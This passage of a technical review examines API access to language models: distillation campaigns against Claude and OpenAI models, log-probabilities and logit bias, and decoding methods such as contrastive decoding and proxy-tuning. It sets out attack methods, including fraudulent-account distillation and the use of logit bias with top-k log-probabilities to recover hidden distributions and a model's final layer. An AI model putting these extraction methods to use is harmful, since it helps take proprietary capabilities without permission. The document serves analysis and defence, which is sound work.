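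OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The study also suggests that a developer who can afford reinforcement learning can make up for much of what the provider hides. With a grader and enough tries, a student model can find its own way of reasoning about a task, and visible answers may be enough to get it started. The exact traces may have taught long-winded reasoning that helps only when the student has room for it, but that is a guess. Neither account reports how large the differences are, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its reasoning private.

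### The campaigns of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over training on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. The figures on the scale of this practice come from the companies and governments that object to it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The main targets were coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic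 model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic thinks the companies wanted practice tasks for reinforcement learning as well as replies to imitate. It also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use a strong model's grades to train a student model without copying any of the strong model's own solutions.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that the six companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They say DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data.

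The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, which could account for some of the entries, but GPT-5 still falls outside the agencies' own dates.

OpenAI described a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. It counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026, and later linked more than 15,000 users to similar activity, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The two-day count averages about four requests per user, too few to trigger an ordinary usage limit. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether a single actor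 was responsible for all of the activity. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the attempts were "not necessarily successful".

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the agencies' accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, and the six companies did not immediately respond (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation during the peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but that its base model had probably been trained on some AI-generated text from the web.

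American companies have also trained models on the output of other companies' models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train the models of his company xAI. Thinking Machines reportedly used a Kimi model, among others, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defending distillation as "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works".

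### How much did distillation contribute?

Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, but gives no measurement. The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Testing this directly would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the American models' text and one without it, which only the accused companies can do.

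The volume of sampled text is a poor guide to how much it improves a model. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than 1% of Anthropic's total, and fewer than a fifth of the examples DeepSeek used to train its own small models. Even several billion tokens would be a tiny share of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek says it used to pretrain V3. But s1 got a large gain from 1,000 traces, so a small amount of well-chosen text can matter a lot, especially at the start of reinforcement learning.

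There is some reason to think DeepSeek could have managed without examples from OpenAI. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model, with no supervised reasoning examples, and the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the R1 paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't be certain DeepSeek had used no examples from OpenAI, but he thought other groups' replications showed that its method probably didn't need them. These results concern R1 and are only weak evidence about models from 2026.

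Some circumstantial evidence suggests that Kimi K3 was trained on proprietary models' outputs. A team from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and other organisations used 90 questions to test open-weight models, giving them the first few words of proprietary models' reasoning and comparing the continuations. According to The Indian Express, Kimi K3's text was strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on certain prompts, while Inkling and a DeepSeek model did not resemble Claude in this way. The researchers warned that this "cannot causally establish distillation". Even if Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on such text, one couldn't tell from the similar wording how much of the model's ability came from it.

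### Defences and their costs

A provider can't make its answers useless for training, because customers need the same answers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues treat this as a contest between the teacher (the provider's model) and the student (the model trained on its outputs). The teacher has to stay useful while the student adapts by giving more weight to the most valuable examples. Researchers have tried altering the teacher's output so that a student learns less from it, but *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that the best of these methods also significantly harmed the teacher's performance. The paper proposes rewriting the reasoning traces instead.

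Providers therefore try to identify accounts used for distillation and treat them differently. The American agencies suggest looking for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. When providers suspect a campaign, the agencies recommend giving it answers with shallower reasoning or inconsistent styles, or switching it to a weaker model without notice, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports. A legitimate customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

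The largest claimed successes against distillation are in protecting hidden reasoning. Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 that distillers were extracting 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens because of new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic says the safeguards wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. It also says it has turned away significant revenue from malicious networks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. OpenAI reports that in its own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

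The companies measured these results themselves, and Anthropic's figure can only cover the extraction the company recognises. Even a large percentage cut may leave a useful amount of text. If a campaign the size of MiniMax's lost 99% of its exchanges, it would still have about 130,000, although s1 suggests that their quality would matter more than their number.

Users can still see a model's final answers, and distillers don't always need an account to get them. Some have been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A provider can ban the accounts it catches, but a developer can keep training on replies it has already stored.

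## Top-k log-probabilities and logit bias

Some APIs return numbers along with the text. The model has to compute the next-token distribution anyway, so a provider can pass on part of it with little extra work. APIs usually give the natural logarithm of each probability. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and −0.69 means a probability of one half. The log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. An interface at this level can offer up to four functions:

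- Generated-token log-probabilities show how likely each token was that the model wrote.
- Top-k alternatives are the k most likely tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities, including tokens that the sampler didn't draw.
- Scoring takes a text that the user supplies and returns the log-probability of every token in it.
- Logit bias adds a number of the user's choice to the logits of chosen tokens before the sampler draws one.

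Logit bias changes what the model writes, while the other three only report what it has calculated.

### Weighing answers by confidence

Majority voting gives a careless solution the same weight as a careful one. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, describe a method called DeepConf that uses top-k alternatives to tell them apart. The confidence at position i is

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

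where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. The minus sign makes this look backwards, but a model that is sure of one token gives the others tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

A long solution can have high average confidence and still contain a bad step, so DeepConf also averages confidence over shorter stretches, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident windows in the solution. It then discards the less confident solutions and takes a vote among the rest, weighted by confidence.

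Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 solutions to every problem with open models, drew 512 of them for each vote, and repeated the draw 64 times. Some of their results on two maths contests, in percent, show how much the effect varies:

| Model and contest | One solution | Plain vote of 512 | Weighted vote of 512 | Weighted vote of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
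| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The last column ranks solutions by the confidence of their final 2,048 tokens, and the weighted vote of all 512 uses average confidence. Weighting alone added at most 0.4 points in each of the 14 combinations of model and test. Nearly all of the gain came from discarding solutions, which lowers accuracy when the model is confidently wrong, as GPT-OSS-120B was on some HMMT problems. Keeping 90% of the solutions is safer but gains much less. A user can't know beforehand which setting will suit a new set of problems, so the 99.9% is a best case. It is also a gain of only about one problem over the plain vote, since AIME 2025 has 30 problems.

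The savings are more dependable. Another version of DeepConf finishes 16 solutions to set a confidence threshold, then cuts off any new solution as soon as its confidence drops below that threshold. On AIME 2025, this reduced GPT-OSS-120B's output from 323 million tokens to 49 million, and accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the plain vote. Part of the saving comes from a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree, which could work with text alone.

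With text access, a user can estimate confidence by sampling the model repeatedly. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends doing this for reasoning traces by giving the model the trace up to some step, sampling continuations, and checking how consistent they are. At ten samples per step checked, this takes far more compute than reading log-probabilities the model has already computed.

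### Labels and permitted tokens

Log-probabilities are also useful for classification. Suppose the company that sorts complaints sees a probability of 0.45 for the token "billing", 0.30 for "delivery", and the rest for words that aren't labels. Dividing by the total for the two labels gives 60% and 40%. Top-k alternatives provide these figures in one request. With only text access, the company could ask a hundred times and count the answers, but the estimate would still have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

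The 60% is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the complaints with that score really are about billing. The company can check this on a few hundred complaints that staff have already sorted, and correct the scores with

σ(a(log p₁ − log p₂) + b)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two labels and the sorted complaints determine a and b. If the model is overconfident, a comes out below 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the 60% becomes 55%. Changing a doesn't change which label wins, but it tells the company which complaints to send to a person. Changing b moves the boundary between the labels, which can raise accuracy when the model favours one of them regardless of the complaint.

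For one-token labels, the company needs only the top-k alternatives. For longer labels, such as "late delivery" and "damaged on arrival", it would naturally use scoring, which means appending each label to the prompt and adding up the log-probabilities of the label's tokens. Longer labels tend to get lower totals because they add more negative numbers, so the company also has to correct for length.

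Logit bias can make the model choose one of the labels. Adding 100 to the logits of both "billing" and "delivery" makes every other token practically impossible, and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 60 to 40 because both received the same bonus. A bias of −100 bans a token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's API allowed biases between −100 and 100 on at most 300 tokens. The method is clumsy for anything longer than a token, because the same bias applies at every position. Providers can instead enforce a format on their own servers. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists this feature as structured outputs, which let customers restrict the form of an answer without setting logit biases.

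### Training on the teacher's probabilities

With the teacher's probabilities, a student can learn from all the likely tokens at once instead of only the sampled one. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the student gives each 0.5. The gradient at the logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, or −0.2 for the first token and 0.2 for the second. Training on a sampled token instead gives −0.5 and 0.5 if the first token is drawn, and the reverse if the second is. The average over many draws is the same, as Lu notes, but the probabilities give a less noisy signal from each token the developer pays for. The developer needs the top-k alternatives at every position of the teacher's text. The missing probabilities outside the top k matter little when a few tokens have most of the probability, and more when many tokens are plausible.

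On-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities on text that the student wrote. Lu, writing for the company Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes one round of training:

1. The student writes an answer, and the software records the log-probability the student gave to each token.
2. The teacher scores the same answer. It generates nothing, so it can process all the tokens in one pass.
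3. For every token, the software subtracts the teacher's log-probability from the student's. If the student gave a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. If they agree, it is zero.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes the tokens with high penalties less likely.

The average of these penalties is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p_θ ‖ p_teacher), which swaps the two distributions used in ordinary distillation. As Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* illustrates, ordinary distillation can start from the teacher's most probable token and look it up in the student, while the reverse version starts from the student's token and looks it up in the teacher. The teacher's top 20 tokens may not include that token, so the developer needs an API that can score a token they supply. The two models also need to split text into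 the same tokens, or the developer needs a way to match them up.

A score for every token shows where the student model went wrong, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole answer. In one of Lu's examples, a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, a small Qwen model did the arithmetic but overlooked that ice melts. The large penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, and not on the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

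Lu started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 of another model's answers. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating a trend to 2 million prompts, Lu estimates that reaching 70% by training on more of the teacher's text would have taken 9 times as much compute, or 30 times if the teacher first had to write that text. Lu also reports the Qwen team's measured results. From a starting score of 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

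In another of Lu's experiments, distillation copied what a model had learned through reinforcement learning, using 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning had. As with the students of DeepSeek-R1, this figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

The teacher can be an earlier version of the student. Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents mixed with chat data. This raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. After distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, the instruction-following score recovered to 83% and the score on questions about the documents rose to 41%.

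Like rewards in reinforcement learning, the penalties can act only on text that the student already writes, so Lu's maths student first trained on another model's answers. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that the reverse divergence also makes the student's outputs less diverse and gives unstable signals where the teacher's predictions are uncertain. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the method was still part of the training of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, and all three teams reported substantial gains.

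### From twenty probabilities to the whole distribution

An API may return log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary. If it also lets customers set a logit bias, they can see any other token by raising it into the top 20.

Let zᵢ be the logit of a hidden token i, and let r be the most likely token, which serves as a reference. The customer adds a large bias B to token i and leaves r alone. If Z′ is the sum in the softmax after the bias, the API returns

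log p′ᵢ = zᵢ + B − log Z′

log p′ᵣ = zᵣ − log Z′

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the unknown Z′:

zᵢ − zᵣ = log p′ᵢ − log p′ᵣ − B

Suppose the API returns only the top two tokens from the toy vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0, so the third is hidden. A bias of 10 raises the third token's logit to 10, and the API then returns log-probabilities of about −0.0005 for it and −8.0005 for the reference token. The formula gives −0.0005 + 8.0005 − 10 = −2, which is the true difference between 0 and 2. Once the customer has every difference, applying the softmax to them gives the original probabilities.

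With k = 20, one slot holds the reference token, so each request reveals 19 others. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering the full distribution at a single position takes about 5,264 requests. Methods that combine several models' logits during decoding need this distribution at every position, so a 1,000-token answer would take over 5 million requests, which is impractical for ordinary use.

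*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes a shortcut for recovering a model's full output distribution through an API. The last layer of a model turns a vector of d numbers into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and d is much smaller than the vocabulary. Any new set of logits is therefore a combination of d earlier ones, so a customer who has already collected d full distributions needs only about d probabilities to work out the rest of a new one. For a model like OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with five alternatives per request, the paper estimates that each full distribution takes 25,000 requests without the shortcut and about 800 with it. It estimates that collecting the first d distributions would cost $512 if the API always gave the same answer to the same request. OpenAI's did not, which raised the estimate to $2,724.

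The same fact exposes part of the model. If a customer keeps collecting distributions from different prompts, eventually every new one is a combination of the old ones, and the number collected by then is d, the width of the model. Carlini and colleagues used this to find that OpenAI's older models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the whole last layer of each for under $20, except for an unknown linear transformation. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo too but withheld it at OpenAI's request, and estimated that recovering the last layer of one version would cost up to $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw a drop in their singular values between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push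 the estimate up.

An attacker who recovers one layer is still far from having a working copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, and Finlayson and colleagues thought that knowing the model's width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. The recovered distributions are more useful for enhancing a model than the recovered layer is.

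### How providers responded

In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped letting customers combine log-probabilities with echo, an API setting that repeated the prompt in the output. Together, the two had given customers the log-probability of every token in their own text. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder or more expensive.

Carlini and colleagues proposed, as one defence, allowing a request to use logit bias or log-probabilities but not both. Customers can still recover the distribution using only logit bias, by raising a token's bias until the model picks it, but the attack then costs about ten times as much. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this added cost. They argued that removing logit bias would work better but would take away a useful feature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's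 developer forum, a customer reports that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias and rejected log-probabilities. That fits the proposed defence, though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

By late 2026, OpenAI customers' access to log-probabilities depended mainly on whether the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, instructs developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request with reasoning switched on, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that switches it off. Hosts and software for open models restrict access less, and other closed providers set their own rules.

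| Model or host | Log-probabilities of generated text | Scoring of supplied text | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning | No | No | November 2026 |
| The same three, with reasoning effort set to "none" | Yes, with alternatives | No | November 2026 |
| Open models on Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service | Yes | Yes | June 2026 |
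| Open models on the user's own server, with the program SGLang | Yes, with alternatives | Yes | July 2026 |

OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for at most 20 alternative tokens per position. Another forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, includes a working request for 20 from the older GPT-4.1 nano. In August 2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed logit bias and log-probabilities among the settings that reasoning models don't support.

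On-policy distillation therefore works with an open teacher but not with GPT-6 Astra. LMSYS (2026) describes training software that runs the teacher on the developer's own SGLang server and can combine its scores with a reward for solving the task. A closed provider could offer scoring without releasing weights, since the developer receives one number per token. Without scoring, a developer could try to get the same numbers by requesting one new token after each prefix of the text and looking for the text's actual next token among the alternatives returned. A 500-token answer would take at least 500 requests, and the interface would have to let the model continue the text exactly where each prefix ends.

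### When the reasoning stays hidden

Even if OpenAI returned log-probabilities for a reasoning model's final answer, they would be worth little. The model writes the answer after its reasoning, so the reported number is the probability of the answer given that reasoning. A user wants to know how likely the model is to reach this answer at all:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(reasoning | question) · p(answer | question, reasoning)

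where the sum runs over everything the model might have thought. Suppose that a model's reasoning ends at 42 in 60% of attempts and at 41 in the rest. Once it has concluded "so the result is 41", it will write 41 with a probability near 1. Every reply then looks about 99% certain, including the 40% that give the other answer. The doubt was in the reasoning, at the point where the two solutions parted. The frying-pan example shows the same effect, since the teacher found the wrong answer quite predictable by the time the student wrote it down.

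According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, the API provides log-probabilities only for the visible output and returns reasoning tokens only in encrypted form. DeepConf needs the missing log-probabilities because it looks for drops in confidence along the solution, and the final answer may be only a few tokens long. Distillation also suffers, because the student can't learn from the answer's probabilities which steps the teacher considered.

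A customer can set the reasoning effort to "none" on models that allow it. This works well for sorting complaints, but hard problems need the reasoning. For those, the customer can ask the same question many times and count the answers. In the example, about 60 of 100 replies would give 42, which shows uncertainty that isn't visible in the log-probabilities, but this costs a hundred times as much as one reply.

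## Decoding methods that need the full next-token distribution

Decoding software can change the next-token distribution before it draws each token. It might subtract a weaker model's scores or add the change that fine-tuning made to a small model's scores. To do this, it needs the full distribution at every position in the answer. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because at each position the two differ only by a constant across the vocabulary, which the softmax cancels.

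### Subtracting a weaker model

Large models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off topic, and small models do so more often. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used this difference to avoid bad text. They ran a large model, the expert, beside a small one, the amateur, and gave each possible next token the score

log p_expert − log p_amateur

A token scores well if it is much more likely under the expert model than under the amateur model. In one passage, the expert favored repeating words such as "Hawaii" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. Subtracting the amateur's log-probabilities from the expert's ranked "1961" above the repeated words.

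Subtraction alone also gives some nonsense tokens high scores. In the same passage, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is so large that the token got the highest score. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens that the expert gave at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely token. Human raters judging coherence preferred the resulting text 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws from the most likely tokens.

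O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to reasoning, with the logits

(1 + β) z_expert − β z_amateur

where β sets the strength of the subtraction. Their expert was Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, and the amateur had 1.5 billion. With β = 0.5, they got these scores, in percent:

| Test | Expert alone | Contrastive decoding |
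|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| GSM8K, majority vote of 20 | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 72.2 | 69.9 |

O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the method amplifies skills that the expert has learned better than the amateur, so it can't help with problems far beyond the expert's ability, such as most of MATH. It also gave no consistent gain when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning. Setting β = 1 lowered the GSM8K score to 44.6%, and using an amateur with 7 billion parameters also made results worse. However, the amateur added only about 3% to the compute, while voting over 20 sampled answers multiplies it by 20. All of these experts were base models from 2023, so today's reasoning models may have less to gain.

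### Adding what a small model has learned

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined three models. They fine-tuned one small model on text with a wanted property (the expert) and another on text with the opposite property (the anti-expert), and adjusted a base model's logits with the difference:

z_base + λ(z_expert − z_anti-expert)

The DExperts paper applies its method mainly to reducing toxic language. When GPT-2 Large continued harmless prompts 25 times each, 52% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. With DExperts, this fell to 13%. Training the small models on about 650 toxic comments took about three minutes on one GPU and was enough to match the strongest earlier method.

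The same equation can transfer a skill. In proxy-tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced, the expert is a small model after fine-tuning and the anti-expert is the same model before it. The difference between them shows what the fine-tuning changed, and the software applies that change to a larger model that nobody has fine-tuned. Here is one step with a vocabulary of three tokens:

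| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logits | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Small tuned model's logits | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Small untuned model's logits | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Tuned minus untuned | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Large model plus the difference | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Probability before | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability after | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning raised the small model's logit for B by 1.5 and didn't change the others. Adding 1.5 to the large model's logit for B makes B the most likely token. The software then samples a token, appends it to the input of all three models, and repeats the step.

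Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, using the 7-billion-parameter model to steer the 70-billion-parameter one. The tuned models were Meta's chat versions in the first two rows below, models trained on the task in the next two, and models trained on code in the last two. All scores are percentages.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
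| AlpacaFarm (following instructions) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, chat tuning | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K, task tuning | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| TriviaQA, task tuning | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| CodexEval (writing functions) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

For chat tuning, Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned 70B model, averaged over five measures. It nearly closed the gap on following instructions and completely closed it on avoiding toxic text, but closed only about half of it on GSM8K. Some of the GSM8K gain may not reflect better maths, since the untuned model often failed to address the question at all. On code, the combination of three models barely beat the tuned 7B model on one test and lost to it on the other, so a user who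 had the tuned 7B model would have gained little or nothing from access to the 70B one.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had arrived at the same equation from another direction. A fine-tuned model's log-probability for a text is always the base model's log-probability plus a remainder:

log p_tuned = log p_base + log (p_tuned / p_base)

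"An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models" splits a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities into the pretrained model's log-probabilities and a remainder, which it treats as a reward learned during fine-tuning. Emulated fine-tuning takes the first term from a model of one size and the remainder from a pair of models of another size. Exact sampling would require normalising the result over every possible text, which is infeasible, so the software normalises over the possible next tokens at each step.

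This let the team vary the sizes of the pretrained and fine-tuned models separately. Combining a large base model with a small model's fine-tuning achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model had over a small one. Combining a small base model with a large model's fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. GPT-4 graded the answers, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern fits the Llama 2 results, where proxy-tuning came closest to direct tuning on trivia and following instructions. The large model supplies the facts and the small one supplies the manner of answering, while skills such as coding seem to require training the large model directly.

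Two methods from 2025 apply the equation to reasoning. *RAST* uses the difference between a small model's logits before and after reinforcement learning. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* uses a small model trained to reason at length. Both methods read the large model's logits at every step.

### Averaging models that split text differently

Two large models can also work together on one answer. In token-level ensembling, the software averages their probabilities for the next token and draws from the average:

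p(i) = w₁p₁(i) + w₂p₂(i), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Majority voting compares finished answers, while combining the models' next-token distributions can prevent a mistake at the token where it would happen. Both models then continue from the same text.

Like the subtractions above, the formula requires token i to be the same token in every model. Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers. *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble* (2024) gives the example of LLaMA, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and ChatGLM, which has 125,696. LLaMA and a third model, TigerBot, shared 53% of their tokens.

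A simple way to combine two models with different vocabularies is to merge the vocabularies and give a token zero probability under any model that lacks it, as *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes. But if one model is about to write "computation" as a single token and the other is about to begin it with "com", the merged list shows two competing tokens even though both models are producing the same word. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires only that the models' tokens agree as written text. This method often translated better than either model alone.

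Another solution is to compute the probability of the next byte instead of the next token, since all text is made of the same bytes. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) used this for proxy-tuning across model families. A pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

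Some ensembles need much less than the full distribution. UniTE, which *LLMBoost* (2025) uses as a baseline, combines only the tokens in each model's top k. This avoids matching up the whole vocabularies, though a token in one model's top k may be missing from the other's. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) picks one model at random for each token and samples from that model alone, so the others don't have to run for that token. If two models give a token probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, picking between them with equal chance and then sampling produces the token half the time, the same as sampling from their average.

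Choosing between the models by coin toss also means the user doesn't need to see any probabilities. They could ask the chosen model's API for one more token, as long as the API can continue a half-finished answer. This works only for methods that average the models' probabilities. Proxy-tuning multiplies probabilities, which a random choice between models can't reproduce.

### Short lists and slow connections

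If an API returns only the most likely token and its probability, the user in the proxy-tuning example learns that A has a probability of 0.67 and that B and C share the other 0.33. The difference of 1.5 multiplies B's weight by about 4.5, so B overtakes A if B's original probability was above 0.15, but the user can't tell whether it was. With only A on the list, the software has to choose A whatever the small models have learned.

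If the API returns only two tokens, the software can still rank A and B correctly, but it gives B a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.59 because C is missing. The error becomes serious when fine-tuning favours a token that the large model would hardly ever write. Liu and colleagues' maths expert had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer, and the proxy-tuned models did the same in at least 99.7% of solutions. The researchers conclude that proxy-tuning can raise even extremely unlikely tokens to the top. Such a token might not be among the 20 that OpenAI's API returns.

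Leaving out unlikely tokens can also be useful, and both DExperts and contrastive decoding do it deliberately. A top-20 list from the expert is often enough for contrastive decoding, which permits only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. If the 20th token falls below that threshold, the list contains every permitted token. This is always true when the top token has a probability of 0.35 or more. The amateur can run on the user's own computer, where all its probabilities are available.

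In 2021, OpenAI's API returned 100 log-probabilities per position, and DExperts used them to steer GPT-3 Ada away from toxic text. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52% to 11%, about the same as with GPT-2, where all the logits were available.

By the time of the proxy-tuning paper, the API returned only five log-probabilities for GPT-3.5 and always started a new reply, so the software couldn't add a token and continue. Liu and colleagues could therefore test only one-token answers. They used 3,531 multiple-choice questions about recent news and took the most likely of A, B, C and D as the answer. For every question they retrieved ten articles and trained Llama 2 7B further on them, which raised the small model's score from 28.4% to 37.2%. Proxy-tuning then raised GPT-3.5's score from 54.2% to 56.5%, a statistically significant gain but a small one for the effort. A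 user who had the articles could have pasted them into the prompt, which might well have helped more. The experiment shows that the equation works on a closed model for one-token answers.

In principle, a user could also do proxy-tuning through logit bias, since both add a number to a token's logit. The user could compute the differences with two small models run locally, send the largest ones as biases, and ask the API for a single token. In the example, a bias of 1.5 on token B gives the right distribution without the API returning any probabilities. OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens would leave out the smaller differences, and the user would still need an API that can continue a partial answer.

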